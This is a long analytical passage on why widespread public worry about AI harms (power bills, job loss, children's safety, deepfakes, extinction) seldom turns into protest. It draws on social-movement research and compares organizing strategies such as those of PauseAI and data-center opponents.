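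Giving up AI products would be a real sacrifice for many people, and there is little sign that many are doing so. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that Americans are highly concerned about AI in general and about specific harms, but that many use it regularly, including for questions about health and budgeting. Landymore (2026), in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, describes a Pew poll that also found negative views alongside record use.

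Continued use is weak evidence of indifference, though. A worker who fears replacement may use AI more in order to keep up. A parent can ask a chatbot about the household budget while keeping her son away from it. Someone who fears extinction may reason, correctly, that one canceled subscription won't prevent it. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users opposed local data centers almost as often as non-users did.

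None of these surveys compares what people would do about different harms. POLITICO's price question was about electricity, Battiston and colleagues' warning was about jobs, and Navigator and Common Dreams dealt with AI or its industry as a whole. Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes, but not what people would do about them. We therefore can't tell from these results whether people who fear extinction are more or less ready to act than people who fear higher power bills.

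### From sympathy to attendance

The gap between agreeing and acting is much older than AI. In the early 1980s, most Dutch people opposed a plan to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands, and a record 550,000 of them demonstrated in The Hague on October 29, 1983. In a 1987 paper that is still a standard reference, the social psychologists Klandermans and Oegema studied how people did or didn't come to take part in this movement. In their sample, 74% opposed the missiles and 4% attended the demonstration, according to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join social movements.

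Klandermans and Oegema divided the path to the demonstration into four steps:

1. Sympathy: the person agrees with the cause, as 74% did.
2. Being reached: someone asks the sympathizer to come, or at least lets her know about the event.
3. Motivation: she wants to go. In the Dutch case, this meant believing that the demonstration would have some effect and knowing other people who planned to attend.
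4. Attendance: she actually goes, unless illness, work or some other barrier stops her. This was the 4%.

Only about one in 18 opponents of the missiles demonstrated against them. A movement can lose this many people without losing nearly all of them at any one step. If 38% of people had got through each of the three steps after sympathy, the share remaining would have fallen from 74% to 28%, then 11%, then 4%. Real losses are less even, and the remedy depends on where they occur. For example, more leaflets about the danger of missiles won't help someone who already agrees but has to work on the day of the demonstration.

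*The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) distinguishes "consensus mobilization", which is persuading people to agree with a cause, from "action mobilization", which is getting those who agree to take part. Most polls on AI measure only agreement. Message experiments mostly test whether people can be persuaded to agree, so they also leave out most of an organizer's work.

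Signing a petition took less effort than demonstrating, and far more people did it. Opponents of the missiles collected 3.75 million signatures, nearly seven times the number of demonstrators, from about a quarter of the Dutch population. The textbook describes a later study, by the same two researchers, of people who intended to sign. After several months, 18.2% had changed their minds, and 14.8% of the rest didn't sign either, so about 70% carried out their intention.

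The 2024 petition about AI did much worse. The table compares it with the Dutch campaign and with a local movement in Pennsylvania.

| Cause | Starting group | Action | Share of the group who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missiles in the Netherlands | People who opposed the missiles | Attended a mass demonstration | About 5% |
| Cruise missiles in the Netherlands | People who intended to sign a petition | Signed it | About 70% |
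| Three Mile Island nuclear plant | Residents who shared a local group's goals | Took part in its activities | 13% |
| AI, in an online experiment | Participants who said they would sign a petition | Signed it | About 7% at most |

Social support and contact probably contributed a lot to the tenfold difference between the two petitions. Some Dutch people dropped out because their commitment was weak, but others lacked support from those around them or contact with others who had signed. Participants in the AI experiment were probably alone at a screen. The Dutch also had a particular government decision to oppose. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured intentions differently, but it is a good reason not to treat the 3% who signed in the AI experiment as a fixed limit.

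### A concrete harm close to home

Three Mile Island is a useful comparison for AI because the harm there was very concrete. In March 1979, an accident at the nuclear plant led over 150,000 people to evacuate temporarily. Residents then formed an organization to keep the plant from restarting and to monitor the cleanup of radioactive material. Of the residents who agreed with those goals, 87% took no part in the organization's activities.

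Only 4% said their reason was that the problem wasn't serious. The most common reason was that they didn't know the organization existed (26%), and another 8% said that nobody had invited them. Together, these people make up about a third who had never got past the second of Klandermans and Oegema's steps. The second most common reason was family and personal preoccupations (18%).

*Micromobilization* calls all 87% "free riders", people who leave the work to others because they will share the benefits anyway. The label seems unfair to residents who had never heard of the organization. Only 5% said they thought others could do the work, although some may have been reluctant to admit it.

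Free riding is still a problem for any movement whose success would benefit everyone, and preventing human extinction is an extreme case. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, adds that people try to guess how many others will take part. If they expect a small turnout, they see little point in going, which keeps the turnout small. How much an action demands of people also matters in ordinary years. In surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, 25 to 26% of people had signed a petition in the past 12 months, 17 to 18% had boycotted a product and 6 to 7% had joined a lawful demonstration.

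### Anger, identity and the belief that action works

Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans write that "grievances abound while protest does not", so researchers have studied why only some people with a grievance act on it. In *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined 182 earlier results on three possible causes of action, which were a sense of injustice, identification with a group, and the belief that the group can succeed by acting together. Each had a medium-sized effect, and each still had one after they accounted for the other two.

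These causes predict what people say they do better than what they actually do. A later and larger analysis found a correlation of 0.43 between group identity and self-reported action, but 0.30 between identity and actual behavior. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.25 for injustice and from 0.40 to 0.24 for the belief in success. Squaring the correlations for identity shows that it accounts for about 18% of the variation in what people report and 9% of the variation in what they do.

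Van Zomeren and colleagues also found that feeling an injustice predicts action better than merely recognizing one. Anger seems to matter most. In a study of migrants that Klandermans describes, anger made people more likely to take part and fear made them less likely to. People who thought they could change things tended to be angrier and less afraid.

This makes it hard to predict action from polls on AI, because questions about concern don't distinguish anger from fear. A woman who is furious with the company whose data center raised her power bill and a man who is so frightened of extinction that he avoids the subject may both say they are "very concerned." The research suggests that she is more likely to turn up at a meeting. Applying a study of migrants to AI takes some guesswork, though, and a person who fears extinction can also be angry at the companies building AI.

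Group identity may also favor local fights. Klandermans says a planned waste incinerator, for example, can make the people of a neighborhood see themselves as a group almost overnight. A data center could easily do the same. Extinction threatens everybody, so there is no obvious group to mobilize. But Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans think a group becomes political when its members blame an outside opponent for a shared grievance, and AI companies could be that opponent for people worried about any of the five harms.

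Van Zomeren and colleagues found that perceived injustice and the belief that action can succeed predicted action better when a disadvantage came from a particular situation or decision than when it was a lasting part of a group's place in society. A town council's vote to rezone farmland is a particular decision. Job losses spread over many employers and years are harder to classify, and people may have no single moment at which to object to them.

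How officials treat people may also matter. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans report a suggestion that unfair procedures could drive protest more than unfair outcomes, although the researchers who proposed it never tested it. It would fit TrueDot's finding that more voters were moved by politicians who don't listen than by the data centers themselves. Distrust of politicians can also discourage people from taking part. In research on migrants, cynics were the most active group if they felt unfairly treated and the least active if they felt fairly treated.

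Most of this evidence is correlational. People who believe in protest may join organizations, or they may come to believe in it after joining, and van Stekelenburg and Klandermans admit that "we simply do not know" which comes first. Experiments avoid this problem, but many measure only what students in a laboratory say they would do.

### The London march

In early 2026, protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind to demand that AI companies slow down. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports an estimated peak of 300 people. Pull the Plug, one of the organizers, counted 500 over the whole day, which included an assembly where people discussed their fears in small groups. It was the biggest protest about AI Britain had seen, but very small for a London protest.

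Pull the Plug was only a few months old, and one of its two founders had also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. The other organizer, PauseAI, has campaigned since 2023 for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, and its leaders spoke about existential risk at the march. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people. Of the protests described here, that one comes closest to showing how many people turn out over extinction alone, although they may have had other worries too.

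People in the larger crowd came for many different reasons. Marchers often named data centers and water use. Three picture-book authors and illustrators worried that AI copies their work and replaces them, and one had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything." A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence feared an AI that destroys humanity while pursuing some trivial goal. Outside Meta's offices, the crowd shouted "no" when asked whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children. Nobody counted how many people came for each reason, so we can't tell from the march which harms concerned them most.

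The environmental worries may partly reflect who invited people to the march. One of its supporters was Global Action Plan, which coordinated several demonstrations against data centers across Britain that weekend. If a teachers' union had supported the march instead, the reporter might have heard more worries about children. The crowd grew roughly tenfold in eight months, but in that time the protest also added a second organizer and a broader set of grievances, and there was more news about AI. Any of these could explain the growth.

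Protests in the United States can also be small. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of "a small group" (the caption's words) holding signs in favor of AI restrictions outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

Such protests are small even though many people are worried. Roughly three in ten Americans are strongly worried about extinction. If one in 18 of them demonstrated, as Dutch opponents of the missiles did, the crowd would be more than 4 million. That is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the Dutch demonstration was the largest in the country's history. Still, it suggests that a movement against extinction loses most of its potential supporters after they already agree with it, because nobody has asked them to come or they see no point in going.

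Interviews with marchers can't show which of those reasons is more common, because they leave out the people who stayed home. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017), a study of a national climate demonstration, notes that researchers rarely compare participants with non-participants, because doing so requires surveying people both before and after the event.

### Organizers, money and opportunity

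Turnout depends on how well people are organized as well as on how strong their grievance is. Klandermans writes that a movement can reach sympathizers through existing networks, such as churches and unions, or build its own network, which takes longer but is more reliable. People worried about their jobs may already belong to a union with staff, dues and a membership list, and parents may know each other through a school. People who fear extinction have no comparable institution that brought them together for another purpose, so PauseAI has to find them one by one.

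How easy it is to take part matters just as much. Most of the roughly 190,000 people who voted to restrict data centers in November's local measures would have voted anyway, while people who marched in London had to give up part of a weekend. The difference in numbers is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the two groups felt.

A head count can also miss how much a few people do. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his death, and his father testified before a Senate subcommittee the following month. Few marchers have done as much, and far more people heard about the case than about the London march.

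Workers have made some of the largest sacrifices so far. About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike in Hollywood for 148 days in 2023, and their demands included limits on how studios could use AI. They won a contract under which a studio can't require a writer to use AI. Pay and staffing were at least as important to them, so the strike doesn't show that they would have given up nearly five months of work over AI alone. The writers also had a long-established union, an employer to bargain with, and a contract that expired on a known date, advantages that most other groups worried about AI can't count on.

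## What the pattern implies for organizing around each grievance

A campaigner choosing among the five harms would want to know how many people worry about each one and how strongly, whether it belongs to an issue voters already rank high, and whether it divides the parties. She would also need a visible opponent and a decision that ordinary people can influence. Finally, she would have to consider how a victory would affect AI itself, because some remedies would slow or change the technology and others would only decide who pays for its side effects.

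### Electricity prices

Power bills are part of the cost of living, the issue voters rank highest, and about half of voters are very concerned about how data centers affect those bills. Most Republicans and most Democrats oppose local data centers. Organizers are opposing a company with a building plan, and a council that meets in public often decides whether to approve it.

People at those meetings don't have to agree on why they came. Spotlight PA (2026) describes separate local fights that draw people over anything from light pollution to "existential fears about AI". Republican officials tend to stress tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democrats tend to stress the environment. Route Fifty's *America’s data center backlash is bipartisan* (2026) gives an example from each side. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80% of the vote in 2024, rural conservatives are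 fighting a 40,000-acre project over its tax breaks, its electricity use and the shrinking Great Salt Lake. In left-leaning Monterey Park, California, voters permanently banned data centers to protect air, drinking water and public health.

Local people don't always get the final say, though. Researchers at Caltech found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but only one Texas county has a ban, compared with 12 in Michigan. Texas counties have little power over land use, which may partly explain the difference. Proposals for statewide bans are before at least 18 legislatures, and many are stuck in committee.

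A local ban is the most direct remedy. In November, the Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and Piqua, Urbana and three others banned them outright, Trapnell reports. Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centers. Brookings expects a faster spread of moratoriums would slow AI development. That is plausible if bans cover whole states, but scattered town bans mostly move construction elsewhere after some delay, because a company that can't build in Piqua can look in the next county.

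The other remedy is to make data centers pay for the power lines and plants they need. Oregon requires this of sites that use 20 megawatts or more, and its largest utility raised data centers' bills by 30%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*. If power makes up a tenth of the cost of building and running an AI data center, a 30% increase would add 3% to the total, which is unlikely to stop a company that expects large profits from AI. This remedy would therefore give households relief without changing AI development much.

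The main objection to building an AI movement on power bills is that people might drop out if power gets cheaper. *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that three-quarters of respondents would be more supportive of data centers if developers offset residents' costs instead of raising them. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) similarly reports that AI companies can weaken support for statewide moratoriums by promising to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. President Trump has already had technology companies, utilities and governors sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" along these lines.

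Still, a person can become "more supportive" of a project and continue to dislike it. Other grievances would also remain. Axios reports that in the Harvard poll, quality of life counted twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that most supporters and most opponents weighed at least five factors, from local resources to the development of AI.

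*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* goes further and argues that talking about costs and benefits wins over only a few percent of people, because the rest don't believe it or had a different objection all along. But a lower monthly bill is harder to ignore than an argument. Oregon could provide a test. If household bills fall there but opposition to data centers doesn't, bills weren't the main reason people objected.

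### Job loss

Worry about jobs is at least as widespread, reaches majorities in both parties and fits under another of voters' top priorities, jobs and the economy. But an opponent is hard to find, because thousands of employers each cut a few positions, at different times and often for several reasons. Dana's firm might not replace a bookkeeper who retires, which leaves nobody to protest on behalf of and no meeting to attend. People who think it is up to them to retrain, as some did in the Seismic focus groups, may not look for an opponent.

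Severance pay would help people who lose their jobs but do little to slow their replacement. Suppose a company replaces an employee who costs $50,000 a year with software that costs $10,000. If the law required six months' pay as severance, the company would owe $25,000 and recover it from the savings in seven and a half months. A much larger payment could make some employers wait, but it might also make them reluctant to hire.

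Retraining doesn't change the employer's decision, and it moves some of the cost to the government. It may also miss part of the grievance. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in focus groups often talked about respect and about being replaceable, and a course in another trade wouldn't do much about either. A contract like the Hollywood writers' goes further by limiting how an employer may use AI. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and everyone else would need a new law, which they can influence mainly through elections.

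### Children's safety

In some polls, fewer people expect AI to harm children's online safety than fear for jobs. But concern about children's safety is strong, and the gap between the parties is small. In a five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 52% of parents worried about their child befriending an AI and 69% about a romantic relationship with one. Voters don't rank children's online safety among the top national issues, so organizers can't gain much support by tying AI to an existing priority.

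Campaigns over chatbots' harm to children have well-known opponents, because each chatbot belongs to a particular company. Parents can sue that company or pressure it directly, ask a school board to restrict its product, or testify before a legislature. In November 2025, after parents sued, the chatbot maker Character.AI stopped allowing minors to have open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

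An age limit restricts what children can use and loses the company some customers. It can also require adults to prove their age, which may turn people who care about privacy against it. The limit doesn't change the model behind the chatbot, so a company could comply fully and still train a more powerful one.

Holding companies liable for harm would do more, because it gives them a reason to look for dangerous behavior before releasing a product. Trippenbach and colleagues also list mandatory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers as possible responses to suicides involving chatbots. These rules could also cover catastrophic risks, but legislators would have to write them broadly from the start or expand them later, because a test of how a chatbot answers a depressed teenager won't detect whether a model can escape human control.

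### Deepfakes

Democrats and Republicans are equally likely to worry about deepfakes, and most people who worry are very concerned. But deepfakes are hard to organize around because their makers are often anonymous and the victims usually don't know each other. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself has a serious grievance, but there is no upcoming council vote for her to try to influence.

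Congress still passed the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House vote was 409 to 2. Hardly anyone defends such images, so the bill needed much less public pressure than one with a powerful opponent would.

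The law restricts one use of AI and requires platforms to remove the images. It does little about political deepfakes, where rules can conflict with free speech, or about scams run from abroad. Even a law that covered all three would have little effect on the development of more capable AI.

### Extinction

Strong worry about extinction is less common than strong worry about concrete harms. Roughly three in ten Americans report it, and it has begun to divide the parties. It doesn't fit under any issue that voters already rank high. Organizers can easily identify their opponents, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI and their leaders are famous. But the decisions that matter belong to those companies and national governments, and a worldwide halt would require several governments to act together.

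One remedy is to require companies to get a government license before they train or release a model above some level of capability. Another is a pause, which PauseAI wants governments to agree on in a treaty. Either could directly slow the development of the most advanced AI. But licensing might slow it only a little if regulators approved nearly every application, and a pause in one country could leave companies elsewhere free to continue.

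The table compares the five grievances. None of them would give a campaigner both an easy fight and a large effect on AI.

| Grievance | Concern | High-ranked issue it fits | Parties | Opponent and decision | Remedy | Effect on AI if the campaign wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | Broad, often strong | Cost of living | Majorities of both oppose local data centers | A developer; a local permit or the utility's rates | Local ban, or a tariff that makes data centers pay | A ban moves or delays buildings; a tariff moves costs |
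| Job loss | Very broad, less so about one's own job | Jobs and the economy | Majorities of both worry | Many separate employers; a union contract or a law | Severance or retraining | Mostly moves costs; a contract can limit use |
| Children's safety | Broad and strong | None directly | Small gap | Chatbot companies; a lawsuit, school rule or law | Age limits | Changes products for minors; liability could change more |
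| Deepfakes | Very broad and strong | None directly | Almost no gap | Often anonymous makers; a law | Criminal penalties and removal rules | Restricts one use |
| Extinction | Strong among about three in ten | None | Growing gap | A few AI companies; a national law or treaty | A license or a pause | Could slow or stop the most advanced AI |

### Do people act on what affects them?

Research on self-interest gives only limited support to a common argument for organizing around concrete harms, that people fight hardest over their own bills, jobs and children. Sears, Lau and colleagues studied American opinion on unemployment, national health insurance, busing, and law and order in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*. Having a personal stake in an issue made very little difference to which policy people preferred or how they voted. Longstanding attitudes,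 such as ideology and party loyalty, mattered much more.

David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed many such studies in 1991 and reached much the same conclusion, but found that self-interest does influence opinion when the stakes are large and clear. For instance, California's homeowners could easily see what they would gain from the state's 1978 property tax cut, and were more likely than renters to support it.

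As with other issues, people often seem to worry about AI harms that don't affect them directly. Retired people worry about jobs, and people without children respond to messages about children. In a poll described in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8% of those who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. The article doesn't give the share among supporters, so the reported results don't show whether living near a data center makes people more hostile. Some opponents may also expect one to be built nearby, or expect a distant one to raise their bills.

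A household can rarely tell how much of its power bill comes from a data center. When POLITICO's pollster put a price on it, $5 a month was enough to reduce support considerably. The stake in extinction could hardly be larger, but nobody can say how likely it is or when it would happen. On this theory, the best grievance to organize around is one whose harm people can put a number on. Listing a data center charge on every power bill would probably help the opposition more than handing out another leaflet.

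Not everyone accepts that self-interest is weak. ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest* presents the view of Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban, who connect typical political opinions to people's demographic characteristics. They discuss the objection that a purely self-interested person wouldn't bother to vote, since one vote almost never decides an election, and reply that they have no strong opinion about why people vote. This matters to organizers because interests could largely determine what people want without explaining why they give up an evening for it.

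Having an opinion on policy is also different from protesting. At Three Mile Island, residents had a large and clear stake, yet most of those who shared the local group's goals took no part. The Black students who joined the sit-ins against segregation in 1960 had an especially negative view of race relations but were optimistic because they believed most white people didn't support strict segregation. A tangible grievance may therefore mobilize people more because it comes with an opponent, a date and a reasonable chance of winning than because it affects them personally. A campaign about extinction could in principle have all three.

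Longstanding attitudes may also play a part in the data center fights. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026) describes a survey of 6,872 registered voters in which views of data centers were closely correlated with views of AI, large technology companies and whether the gains from AI would be shared fairly. The researcher Andy Masley thinks that people mostly mean what they say about water, noise and bills, and warns movements against assuming "secret motives". The correlation could also arise because residents who are angry about a data center come to dislike the company that built it. Annenberg's comparison of heavy AI users with non-users also supports Masley's view.

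### Leading with concrete harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to begin with jobs, children and relationships. Their best argument is that companies and officials settle policy among themselves as long as few voters care about AI, and everyday harms are the quickest way to make more voters care. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually became one political cause. The comparison is also discouraging for them, because climate change, the most distant of the environmental problems, still ranks near the bottom of voters' priorities.

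A campaign doesn't need the whole public, according to a report based on a survey in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The report identifies two groups that worry about AI and often take part in politics. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20 million people, use AI a lot, fear for their jobs and often protest. "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million, are somewhat older, sign petitions and worry more about society than about their own work. These estimates rely on people's accounts of their own activism, which they usually overstate.

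A campaign that wins on concrete harms could end there. If a utility lowers household bills and Character.AI keeps minors out, legislators can say they have dealt with AI. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the strategy could stall at age limits or symbolic bans that calm the public, or that industry could dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic. They argue that campaigners must deliberately connect each harm to broader rules. This is easier with a suicide linked to a chatbot, which raises questions about safety testing, than with a power bill.

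It may also be dishonest for a campaigner who fears extinction to talk only about water at a county hearing. She may be right about the water, but her neighbors could feel used when they learn why she came. They might also want her to leave once the developer agrees to recycle its water.

### Speaking plainly about extinction

PauseAI and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefer to tell people directly that AI could kill everyone. Their best argument is that severance pay can address complaints about lost jobs, and a tariff can address complaints about bills, without anyone having to stop building more powerful AI. Someone who wants a worldwide halt therefore has to give a reason serious enough to justify one.

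Supporters of this approach can also argue that a small committed public may be enough. In The Argument's survey, about 2% of registered voters thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues. The same share of the roughly 110 million people who voted in the 2022 midterms would be 2.2 million, or about 5,000 in an average congressional district. A representative who never hears about extinction would notice if even a tenth of them wrote to her. PauseAI thinks such pressure from voters is what is missing, because a legislator can find the case for a pause convincing and still do nothing if no voters will thank her for acting.

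But the best-known examples of small groups beating majorities involve blocking something. Opponents of gun control only have to keep a bill from passing, and opponents of a data center only have to stop a permit. An issue public of 2% has a much harder task in winning a pause, which would require new laws, and probably a treaty, against the wishes of some of the world's richest companies.

People worried about extinction also have no local decision to contest. Dana can go to a county hearing and see within weeks whether it helped, while Luis, who finds extinction appalling, has nowhere comparable to go. Campaigners can partly make up for this by choosing decisions to contest, such as a vote on a licensing bill or the release of a new model. But people would still have to travel to a capital or a company's headquarters, or at least write to someone who may not answer.

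### Combining the two

The London march and Engagious' second script both combined extinction with other grievances, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that raising extinction needn't distract people from the rest. Most of these grievances also involve the same few companies, which gives a mixed crowd a common opponent.

Artists may be especially useful allies for PauseAI because the large models that learn from their work are the same general type as the models PauseAI wants to stop. If courts or legislators required permission for all training data, developing such models would become slower and more expensive. A campaign against facial recognition has less in common with PauseAI, because police could keep using the technology during a pause on more advanced AI. Some campaigners against algorithmic discrimination also distrust talk of extinction, so if the movement invited everyone,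 its members could spend their time arguing with each other.

A mixed coalition can also lose members when one of its groups gets what it wants. Suppose 60 of 100 people at a rally came about power bills, 30 about jobs and 10 about extinction. If a new electricity tariff satisfies three-quarters of the first group, the rally loses 45 people, nearly half its size, without any change in AI development. Demands that serve several groups would reduce this risk. Independent safety testing, for example, could protect children and help detect dangerous abilities.

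A general moratorium on data centers could satisfy people worried about bills and also slow AI, but some of its supporters might drop it well before people who fear extinction would. In the poll that Axios describes, 49% supported a moratorium on new construction, while only 34% opposed a data center near their home, so at least 15% supported the moratorium without opposing a data center nearby. Axios suggests that some people may see a temporary stop as a way to get answers about costs and water. They could support building again as soon as companies gave good answers.

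### The comparison with genetically modified crops

Supporters of all three strategies can take some hope from the campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe. In the mid-1980s, most Europeans had barely heard of the technology. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition grew from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products. In June 1999, five governments refused to accept any new approvals, which led to a moratorium that lasted several years.

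The activist Bill Moyer used the term "trigger event" for a shocking, widely publicized incident that suddenly makes people see a problem. Europe had several within a year. In 1996, the British government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness, and the first GM crops arrived from abroad. In February 1997, scientists presented Dolly, the cloned sheep. People lost trust in food regulators and began to see genetic technology as unnatural, even though neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with the safety of GM food.

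It is hard to tell how much these events contributed, because campaigners stepped up their protests and newspapers became more hostile in the same period, and many Europeans were already skeptical. Still, the case makes it plausible that an issue near the bottom of voters' priorities can rise within two or three years, and that the trigger need not be a smaller version of the disaster people fear. A wave of layoffs or another teenager's death might raise concern about AI more than a failed safety test would.

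The campaign didn't need huge crowds, either. Small groups attracted attention by dressing as superheroes to enter the offices of the seed company Monsanto, or by undressing at a world food summit. They also had a villain in Monsanto, which they nicknamed "Monsatan". PauseAI's early slogans were about probabilities, for example that a 10% chance of extinction is too high. The research on anger suggests that an accusation would work better, such as that company leaders admit the danger and continue anyway.

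European campaigners against GM food had advantages that campaigners against AI mostly lack. Green parties sat in several governments, and each country could act alone. Shoppers lost almost nothing by refusing GM food, since it was hardly cheaper or better, and a supermarket that ignored them risked losing customers to a competitor. Many people, however, like using AI. A pause on more powerful models wouldn't take away the chatbots they already have, but they would have to believe that to support a pause.

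The alarm a trigger event causes can also fade, as worry about extinction did after April 2023. In Europe, organizations were ready to turn alarm into bans and supermarket policies before it faded, whereas PauseAI was only just forming in 2023.

The biggest difference is that European campaigners against GM crops could succeed in their own region even if other countries grew them. Europe kept the crops almost entirely out of its fields, with only around 0.1 million hectares planted in 2018, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. A town can likewise count it as a success when a data center goes elsewhere. But a country that stopped building advanced AI on its own would not be protected from extinction if another country continued.
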